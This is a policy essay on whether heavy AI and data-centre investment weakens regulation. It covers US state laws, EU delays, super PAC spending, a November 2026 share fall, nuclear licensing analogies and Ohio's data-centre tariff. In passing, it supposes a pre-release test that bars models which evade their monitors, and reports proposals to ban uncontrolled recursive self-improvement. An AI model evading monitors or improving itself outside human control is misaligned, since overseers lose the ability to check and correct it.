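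Two governors also cited investment when they vetoed bills. In March 2025 one of them, Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, rejected rules for AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, partly because he thought the rules would discourage new business investment. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, but the bill did not concern them, and Youngkin, a Republican, might have vetoed it anyway.

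The other veto is more informative. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to pause the construction of large data centres until late 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, said a pause was appropriate but vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. This case nearly passes the counterfactual test, because Mills indicated she would have accepted the bill if it had exempted that project.

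The data centre in Jay had not yet been built. Youngkin was also talking about investment that Virginia hoped to attract, and the state's existing data centres could not have moved. Politicians who have cited investment as a reason for restraint have mostly meant future growth and jobs, as Lindblom's theory would predict. They have seldom argued that a rule would waste money already spent.

Colorado's reasons for weakening its AI law are less obvious. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and housing. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to notify people. Broadband Breakfast reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law, and that the state replaced it before any court ruled.

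This resembles the regulatory chill that critics of investment treaties describe, though the threat was a court order rather than a claim for compensation. But many of the Colorado law's critics were ordinary employers and small software firms, which had invested little in AI. They objected to the cost of complying, and might have objected just as strongly without a data centre boom.

### Delay in Europe and Britain

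The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loan applicants. The companies that sell them must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

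The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would follow to comply were late, and without them a company could not easily show that it had done enough. But the Commission had known for some time that the standards were late. In July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesman said there would be none. The Commission proposed the delay four months later, as part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive.

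The delay did not change the duties of the companies that had invested the most in frontier AI, so protecting that investment is a poor explanation for it. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A government that mainly wanted to protect AI investors would presumably have delayed these rules first.

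The sixteen-month delay may exempt some systems indefinitely. The Act does not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Under the original timetable, a hiring system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Under the new one, its maker can keep selling the same system after December 2027 without complying.

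Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and that they worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In September 2025, American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain, which still has no law imposing such rules.

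Little of the money invested in AI was in place when British ministers first hesitated to regulate it, so existing investment can't have been the main obstacle. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $4.5 billion in Britain and $109 billion in the United States. Ministers probably hoped to attract investment, but they also wanted a trade agreement and good relations with Washington, and we can't tell from the timing which mattered most.

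### The states that regulated anyway

California has regulated large AI developers, even though it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and so had more reason than most states to worry about upsetting AI investors. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

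SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire independent auditors, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. An earlier version of SB 53 also required audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents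 within 72 hours.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by enacting SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped, even though companies had committed far more money to AI by then. That counts against the idea that rules must weaken as investment grows, although Illinois has fewer frontier companies to lose.

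California and New York kept the disclosure and reporting duties in their bills but removed those that could have stopped a release or led to heavy penalties. The companies had little reason to fight what remained, and Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate. States with large AI industries can therefore regulate them, but it is still unclear whether a state could pass a rule that would cost the companies a great deal.

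Six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning.

The federal government's record is mixed. The FTC, which had proposed treating some state laws as overridden, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can do this under its existing powers. So far it has only asked for information, but Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

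In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, even though his administration had promised to leave the industry alone.

### Data centres and the voters

Local opposition has cost investors more than any of these laws. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

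Residents have mostly complained about electricity bills, water and noise. A town that turns down a data centre for those reasons refuses a large investment without deciding anything about the safety of AI models. A town can refuse more easily than a national government because the developer may build elsewhere, and the wider economy still benefits. If enough towns refuse, however, the developer will have nowhere to build.

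These votes also mostly concern unbuilt projects. California's nuclear moratorium likewise stopped planned reactors but spared those under construction. Closing a working data centre would be a much harder test, and American voters have hardly tried it.

In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Some of them may have wanted more data centres, but the ballot measures suggest that most did not.

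### What did the industry's election money achieve?

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Stan reports that these groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That is about 0.01% of what four hyperscalers expect to invest in 2026, so the industry could have afforded far more.

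The money also came from two opposing sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from going towards elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own.

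The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count of federal records gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future could claim to have punished an opponent but did not get a friendlier member of Congress.

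Both groups then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans whom either group supported in close races also lost.

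It was a bad year for Republicans in general, so AI money may not have caused these defeats, but it did not prevent them. In October, Altman had already said that AI money in politics was not working.

The spending could still have an effect that election results don't capture. Sledge explains that both groups copied a cryptocurrency super PAC that had aimed to frighten politicians by making an example of a few. A state legislator who saw what Bores faced might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. We would not hear about that decision, which is also why regulatory chill is so hard to measure.

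### The share fall of 5 November 2026

The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the biggest companies in that index, lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Investors feared that the Democrats would slow data centre construction and regulate AI more strictly.

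Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk. That capacity might arrive late or not at all, but data centres already running would stay open. The estimate assumes that the pauses happen.

The fall is evidence against the strong version of lock-in. If investors had believed their money made AI too important to regulate, an election should not have worried them. They evidently thought a new Congress and new governors could seriously damage their plans.

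But the fall also showed politicians that a strict law might hurt share prices, and therefore voters' pensions. A member of Congress who wants a strict rule must now expect opponents to cite 5 November. Genomics shares had fallen similarly in March 2000, after a statement that changed no law.

This use of the figure would be misleading, because share prices reflect only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. Suppose Congress made data centres pay $10 billion a year for power lines that households would otherwise pay for. Shareholders would lose $10 billion a year and households would gain the same amount, but share prices would reflect only the loss.

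We also can't tell from the size of the fall what kind of regulation investors expected. If harsh limits would halve the value of AI companies, and the election raised the chance of such limits from 5 to 15 per cent, share prices should fall by about 5 per cent. They should also fall by about 5 per cent if mild limits would reduce the companies' value by a tenth, and the election raised the chance of those limits from 10 to 60 per cent.

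### Was the election really the cause?

AI shares were already falling before 5 November. The Nasdaq Composite had dropped about 7 per cent from its 6 October record before trading began that day, and it closed nearly 12 per cent below the record. More than half of the decline therefore came earlier, when interest rates had risen and investors were asking whether AI spending would pay off. Some of them may have been selling because they expected the Democrats to win, so even the earlier losses could be partly political.

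The timing does not quite fit the political explanation. On 4 November, when the result was already known, share prices rose overall because investors were relieved that control of Congress was not in doubt, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Data centre shares fell that day, however. Investors may have needed another day to see how much the governors' races mattered. One strategist quoted by The Straits Times considered those races the main threat to construction. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa, for instance, had won in Texas, where companies are building many data centres.

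A proper event study would compare each company's fall with what the wider market and its own past behaviour would lead us to expect. The closing figures allow a rough version:

| Type of company | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | AMD 17%, Nvidia 9% |
| Firms that rent out AI computing | Nebius 15%, CoreWeave 10% |
| Data centre operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, more than 14% each |
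| Power companies and their suppliers | GE Vernova 7.4%, Constellation Energy 2.5% |
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft 3.6%, Amazon and Alphabet 2.2% each |

Companies that build or equip data centres lost the most. Alphabet lost relatively little, even though it develops frontier models and would have to obey any new safety rules. *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 was down 3.9 per cent by early that afternoon, more than Alphabet lost by the close. Investors seem to have worried much more about planning permission and electricity than about safety tests.

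The same pattern would appear if investors had become more nervous about debt. Nebius and CoreWeave depend on borrowing, and both had lost at least half their value since 6 October. Alphabet and Amazon have profitable older businesses that would survive either regulation or trouble with debt. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) attributes the fall to both fear of regulation and fear of poor returns. The two fears probably reinforced each other, because a firm that has borrowed heavily to open a data centre in 2028 can't afford a year's delay.

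### What did lawmakers do afterwards?

There is little sign that the fall frightened the Democrats into becoming more cautious in the following weeks. On the day of the fall, Senator Chuck Schumer, who expected to become majority leader, said that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres would be one of his priorities. The next day lawmakers and their aides described plans for independent tests of advanced models and clearer liability when AI causes harm.

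Two weeks later Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for majority leader to have a plan for regulation on their first day. In his letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he proposed a special Senate committee on AI and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without human control. Such a ban would affect the leading companies far more than any rule in SB 53. Hickenlooper did not mention the fall in share prices.

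Trahan published her proposal for a federal floor on the same day, so her position became less favourable to the industry after the fall. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists investigations that members of Congress say they will open into AI companies, chipmakers and data centres. In early December, Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio was preparing a single large bill on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Democrats think the rapid growth of AI requires action.

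All of this was easy to say, because the new Congress does not meet until 3 January 2027 and nobody has had to vote on a bill that might hurt the economy. Share prices also partly recovered, and Anthropic sold its shares successfully on the day Hickenlooper wrote his letter. Lawmakers might behave differently if AI companies were laying off workers in their states.

Democrats also know that Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 votes in the Senate. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least eleven Republican votes. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, nonetheless told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people thought, because a crisis could win over the opposition and because Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress has to pass every year.

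### China, ideology and legal doubt

Trump's veto threat points to ideology as a reason for federal restraint. Londono (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects only light regulation to get past an administration that prefers a light touch. Companies had invested practically the same amount in AI the day before the election as the day after, yet the incoming Congress had very different plans from the old one. Party therefore matters a great deal when the amount invested stays the same.

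Ideology does not fully explain these decisions either. Nearly every Republican senator voted against the ten-year ban on state laws, and some of the Democrats who wanted AI companies to grow in their states opposed SB 1047. Investment can also shape ideology, since a party that receives large donations from technology investors may come to share their opinions. It is much harder to tell whether the donations changed anyone's mind than to trace them.

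Competition with China is the reason politicians give most readily for holding back, and it appeals to both parties, but some politicians who cite it still want regulation. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that the senator wants to race China and still regulate frontier models the way governments regulate aeroplanes and nuclear weapons. Since 2023, China itself has required many companies to submit their chatbots for a security assessment before offering them to the public. Political censorship is one of the aims, so the policy is a poor model for a democracy, but it shows that a country can race and regulate at the same time.

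Legal uncertainty probably encouraged Colorado to retreat from its law before a court had ruled on it. It has also protected other states, because neither the president nor the FTC has clear authority to cancel their laws, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC has repeatedly pointed out.

Elsewhere, countries with more invested in AI don't consistently have weaker rules. South Korea wants to be a leading AI power and has large chipmakers to protect, but its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before any fines. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that contains no penalties. Britain had less to protect than South Korea and still has no such law. These countries are few and differ in many other ways, so comparing them can rule out only the simplest theory, that more investment always means weaker rules.

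American states make a better comparison because they share a president, a rivalry with China and a national stock market. California and New York have large AI industries and passed safety laws, though weaker ones than their legislators first proposed. Maine has hardly any AI industry, and its governor gave up a moratorium for the sake of one project. This may be because California's AI companies would find it hard to leave, since they depend on people who already live there, while a developer who has not started building in Maine can choose another state.

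## Which policies keep later choices open, and what do they cost?

Governments have usually found it easier to refuse a new reactor or data centre than to close one that is running. A government that wants to keep its options open can settle the hardest questions before anyone spends much, or reduce what the public would pay if the rules change later. Both approaches have costs, and investors do not always bear them.

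### One licence before construction

In 1989 the NRC gave American utilities the option of a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. Under the older procedure, the NRC made its final safety finding when a plant was nearly complete, a timing Justice Douglas had objected to in 1961. With a combined licence, the NRC approves the design and site and holds the main public hearing before construction starts. The licence also lists the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass. Before loading fuel, the owner has to show that the plant matches what the NRC approved.

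The NRC issued the first combined licences in 2012, and by 2018 it had licensed 14 reactors this way. Utilities never built ten of them, so those decisions cost little to reverse. The owners of two reactors in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The last two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. The combined licence rightly moved the safety decision to before construction, but it could not stop owners from losing money on a plant that the NRC considered safe.

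It also made small changes harder. In 2012 inspectors found that steel bars in the foundation of one Vogtle reactor did not match the licensed design, and the owners had to get a license amendment before they could pour the concrete.

The older two-step procedure still exists and suits a design that engineers expect to change. The Tennessee Valley Authority used the procedure to get the first American construction permit for a small modular reactor. *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the utility has "not yet decided" whether to build.

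A licence for a large AI training run would have to work differently from a reactor's combined licence, because developers can't predict a model's abilities as well as engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour. Before a $2 billion run, a regulator could set the tests for release but couldn't promise that the model would pass. For example, it could bar release if the model evades its monitors in more than one trial in a thousand. The developer would then know the standard before spending the money, and officials would find it awkward to relax the standard afterwards. But tests chosen in advance can miss unforeseen dangers, so the regulator would need the power to add more. Investors would then lose some of the certainty that made the combined licence attractive.

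Data centres are easier to license early, since their main local effects are predictable. A regulator could settle the power and water supply before construction and require equipment that can meter or cut off computing while it is still cheap to install.

### Setting money aside for closure

Reactor owners in the United States must also set aside money to dismantle their plants, usually in a trust fund that they can't spend on anything else. This removes one reason to keep a plant open, the fear that taxpayers will have to pay to dismantle it.

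Suppose dismantling a plant will cost $600 million and the owner pays $15 million a year into a fund for 40 years, ignoring interest. If the government closes the plant after 20 years, the fund is $300 million short, which gives the government a new reason to let the plant run. Paying the full amount at the start avoids this but ties up $600 million that the owner could have used elsewhere.

Governments have often asked companies for too little money to cover cleanup. The minimum bond for an oil or gas lease on American federal land stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, far less than it can cost to plug one well. In 2017, Germany made its reactor owners pay about €24 billion into a public fund for nuclear waste, and in return the state took on the risk that storage will cost more.

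A closed data centre leaves much less to clean up. The expensive things it leaves behind are the power lines and substations that a utility built to serve it.

### How Ohio charges for reserved capacity

Much like the mining company in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, a utility that builds a line for one data centre can't move it, and the customer may use less power than promised. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped signing agreements with new data centres around Columbus in March 2023. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved new terms for data centres that need more than 25 megawatts, saying they would protect other customers from the cost of underused investments (PUCO, 2025).

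Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer reserves capacity, has up to four years to build up to it, and then stays for another eight years. At each stage, the customer pays for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less. The minimum is slightly lower for small data centres.

Suppose a company reserves 200 megawatts and connects directly to the high-voltage network. The tariff book of AEP Ohio (2026) puts the transmission charge for such customers at $6.74 a month per kilowatt. Leaving out the electricity itself and some smaller charges, the company owes at least this much:

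| Year | Share of capacity reserved | Least the company pays for | Minimum transmission charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 85 MW | $6.9 million |
| 2 | 65% | 110.5 MW | $8.9 million |
| 3 | 80% | 136 MW | $11.0 million |
| 4 | 90% | 153 MW | $12.4 million |
| 5 to 12 | 100% | 170 MW | $13.7 million a year |

The total over twelve years is about $149 million. If a new law or weak demand for AI cut the site's use to 60 megawatts in year five, the company would pay $4.9 million a year if charged only for what it used, $9.7 million under the 60 per cent minimum that applies to older data centres, and $13.7 million under the new tariff. The line costs the same in all three cases, so other customers would have to cover most of what the company did not pay. The new tariff leaves them less to cover, so officials considering a strict rule for AI have less reason to worry about household bills.

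A customer can end its contract five years after the build-up period, but leaving then doesn't reduce what it owes, because the exit fee is three years of minimum charges and only three years remain. If it cancels before the site is connected, it must repay everything the utility has spent building for it.

The protection is weaker against bankruptcy. At the start, the company must provide collateral worth half of its minimum charges, or about $75 million in this example. That amount falls by a year's charges for each year the company pays on time, so it would run out during year seven, with five more years and about $69 million still to pay. AEP Ohio can reassess the collateral if the customer's finances worsen, but a customer in trouble may not be able to provide more. It is also unclear whether the customer would still have to pay if a government closed the site. The tariff makes a customer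 pay if it chooses to use less power, and a company under a closure order could argue that it had no choice.

### Did the tariff work?

Before the tariff, developers had asked AEP Ohio about more than 30,000 megawatts. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that developers paid for formal studies of 13,023 megawatts and had signed contracts for 5,642 by February 2026. In Tomich's *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (2026), AEP Ohio's director of economic development said the rules were working as intended by separating real projects from "tire kickers".

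The drop from 30,000 to 13,023 is weak evidence because an enquiry was not a commitment. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, argues that the 30,000 figure was always speculative, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. The drop from 13,023 to 5,642 is stronger evidence because those developers had paid up to $100,000 for each study and controlled the land. But some of them may have taken sound projects to another state.

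Better information could prevent a good deal of unnecessary building. In September 2025, AEP gave the regional grid operator a forecast that counted 85 per cent of the 13.0 gigawatts under study, or 11.1 gigawatts (AEP 2025). Developers signed for about half of that. A utility that had built for the forecast would have spent money on lines for customers who did not sign.

The biggest gap is in the tariff's coverage. Although it took effect before most of the construction, data centres had already signed for 12,219 megawatts, about two-thirds of everything AEP Ohio has under contract. Those data centres keep the 60 per cent minimum and their existing contract terms.

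Other states have adopted similar rules. SEPA's *What is a large load tariff* counts 104 approved or proposed tariffs and service rules in 37 states by the end of June 2026. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill that analysts cited in Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) say would "largely reinforce" the trend. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) calls these tariffs the strongest legal tool now available for protecting customers from failed projects.

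But they don't settle who pays for the shared parts of the grid. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a non-profit, told Utility Dive that many states have yet to divide up those costs, and that other customers' rates could still rise. Similarly, according to the subtitle of Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), "pay your own way" is not a simple solution.

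### What can an investor claim to have relied on?

AEP Ohio's tariff book includes a notice that the commission may change or cancel any of its rates and rules. The company's website describes older data centres as "grandfathered" for now, but adds that this could change. An investor who has read both can hardly claim to have been promised fixed terms. The commission used its power to change the terms in August 2026. Data centres that want AEP Ohio to buy their electricity must now give notice and pay the whole cost of buying it separately, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026). The order covers both old and new data centres.

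Courts may also give little weight to projects that have only been proposed. The village of Lordstown, Ohio, banned new data centres a few days after a developer submitted a plan for one. The state's Supreme Court unanimously refused to make the village consider the plan, according to Law360's *Ohio Justices Say Moratorium Ends Data Center Site Plan*.

A review date has a similar effect. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and earns $25 million a year for 20 years, and its exemption from a safety rule lasts five years. The owner recovers the investment in four years, before the exemption ends, and can't reasonably claim to have counted on all 20 years. If Germany's 2010 extension of its reactors' lives had included an early review, the owners would probably have had a weaker claim to compensation when the government reversed the extension. The same method would work for the EU's high-risk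 AI systems, some of which may be exempt from the AI Act indefinitely because they were on sale before its rules applied. Legislators could end that exemption after five or six years, when most of today's AI chips will be due for replacement.

A sunset clause goes further and ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This helps most when the rule favours investors, because the industry then has to win a new vote to keep its advantage. Industries often win that vote. Congress first capped nuclear liability for ten years, and in 2024 it extended the cap until 2065. When the rule is a safeguard, a sunset clause helps the safeguard's opponents, who only have to wait for it to expire. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004.

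Legislators can also write a schedule into a law for tightening its requirements. In 1990 California ordered large car makers to make 2 per cent of their sales zero-emission by 1998 and 10 per cent by 2003. The batteries were not ready, and in 1996 the state dropped the targets for all years before 2003. The more successful Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and to review the science at least every four years. After reviews in 1990 and 1992, governments agreed that rich countries would stop using most of these chemicals by 1996. The reviews were not the only reason for the success, because chemical companies had found substitutes by then.

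### Technologies that are cheap to correct

Collingridge wanted governments to avoid the problem by choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to fix. He borrowed from another of Lindblom's theories, in which policy improves through small steps as rival groups each press their own case. Collingridge thought this worked only if the steps could be small. Nuclear power could not be developed in small steps, and he concluded that such inflexible technologies should not be developed at all.

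At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Andy Stirling made a less drastic case for keeping several technologies going. He said that energy planners neglect how one technology can crowd out others. His example was gas turbines, which came from aviation and quickly transformed electricity supply in the 1980s, to the surprise of most planners. But he added that diversity does not mean "do everything", and that a country can reasonably drop an option that is too slow or too expensive. Joly suggested at the same workshop that a dispute is easier to negotiate when people can choose how much of something to have than when they face a yes or no. Planners could debate the size and type of reactors, for instance, as well as whether to have any.

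A hospital can keep later choices open by using a small model built to read scans instead of a general-purpose one, and by keeping enough radiologists to manage without either model. A government can buy from several suppliers and insist on being able to switch. But several suppliers would add little diversity if they all trained similar models on the same chips.

Models that anyone can download free users from depending on one company, but nobody can recall them once copies have spread. A government may therefore find it almost impossible to correct a technology that users could easily abandon.

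Keeping several technologies going also gives up some of the savings from scale. Supporting a second technology is cheapest at the start, as in Arthur's model, but even that money is wasted if the technology turns out to be no better than the first, and a government can't support every candidate.

### The case for predictable rules

Investors demand a higher return when a future rule could make their project worthless. Suppose they want 8 per cent a year from a $1 billion project, then come to see a 3 per cent chance each year of such a rule. To still expect 8 per cent, they must aim for about 11 per cent. If the project repays them evenly over 20 years, the yearly payment rises from $102 million to $126 million, or 23 per cent. If it repays them over five years, the payment rises by only 8 per cent.

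Uncertain rules do the most damage to long-lived infrastructure. They might barely slow chip purchases while stopping a wind farm or transmission line that would have made AI cleaner. The public would not notice the loss, because the project would never have been proposed.

*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AEP Ohio's tariff risks sending billions of dollars of investment and thousands of construction jobs to other states. Technology companies had proposed a looser tariff covering all large electricity users. Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff* reports that their trade group objected to singling out one industry. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains that the minimum charges raise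 the utility's revenue, and cites its own expert's warning of several billion dollars in new costs for customers.

The collateral rule also favours the largest companies. In the 200-megawatt example, a customer with a good credit rating and more than $746 million in cash provides no collateral, while a newcomer must provide $75 million. The policy is meant to limit the public's dependence on AI companies, but it could concentrate that dependence on fewer of them.

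These are good reasons to avoid surprises, but rules can still change. The World Bank's chapter found that companies fear sudden changes more than regulation itself. A timetable published in advance should worry investors less than a regulator who may act at any moment, and it still lets the government correct a mistake.

### Laws built around one way of making AI

A rule written early can also be wrong about the technology. American reactor licensing developed around light-water reactors and still makes other designs harder to approve. Caputo (2025) worries in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI law is developing in the same way around pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text.

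For several years, developers improved models mainly by pretraining them with more data and computing power. This helped regulators, because only a few companies could afford it and their use of chips and energy was easy to track. The EU's AI Act therefore presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶.

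By January 2025, larger pretraining runs were reportedly giving disappointing results, perhaps because good text was running short. Companies had begun to improve their models by letting them compute for longer before answering. Caputo argued that if this continued, the thresholds would miss dangerous models. More companies might also reach the frontier, leaving regulators used to watching a handful unable to keep up, and export controls on chips would lose much of their purpose.

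The objection is partly right. The AI Act is less tied to pretraining than Caputo suggests, because its preamble counts later training as well. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and another 4 × 10²⁴ for later training. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would be over the Act's threshold, while pretraining alone would not. But if the developer skipped the later training and let the model run a hundred times longer on each question, the count would stay at 8 × 10²⁴, under the threshold.

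Computing is still important. The four largest hyperscalers have nearly tripled their capital spending in two years, and the largest training run that OpenAI paused in August 2026 was for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Caputo had predicted that companies would look for new ways to turn computing into better models. A regulator could respond by counting all the computing a model uses and having cloud companies report unusually heavy use. This would require learning more about what customers are doing, and it might fail if dangerous uses turned out to need little computing.

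Caputo has more confidence in transparency and in regulators with enough expertise to test models themselves, because both remain useful however developers build their models. California's incident reports are an example of such transparency. Electricity tariffs also remain useful, since a megawatt of reserved capacity costs the grid the same whatever the chips are doing. A training licence with detailed tests would become outdated much sooner.

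Thresholds can remain useful if somebody has the power and the duty to change them. The AI Act gives both to the European Commission. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them, and AI companies will be able to lobby against each one.
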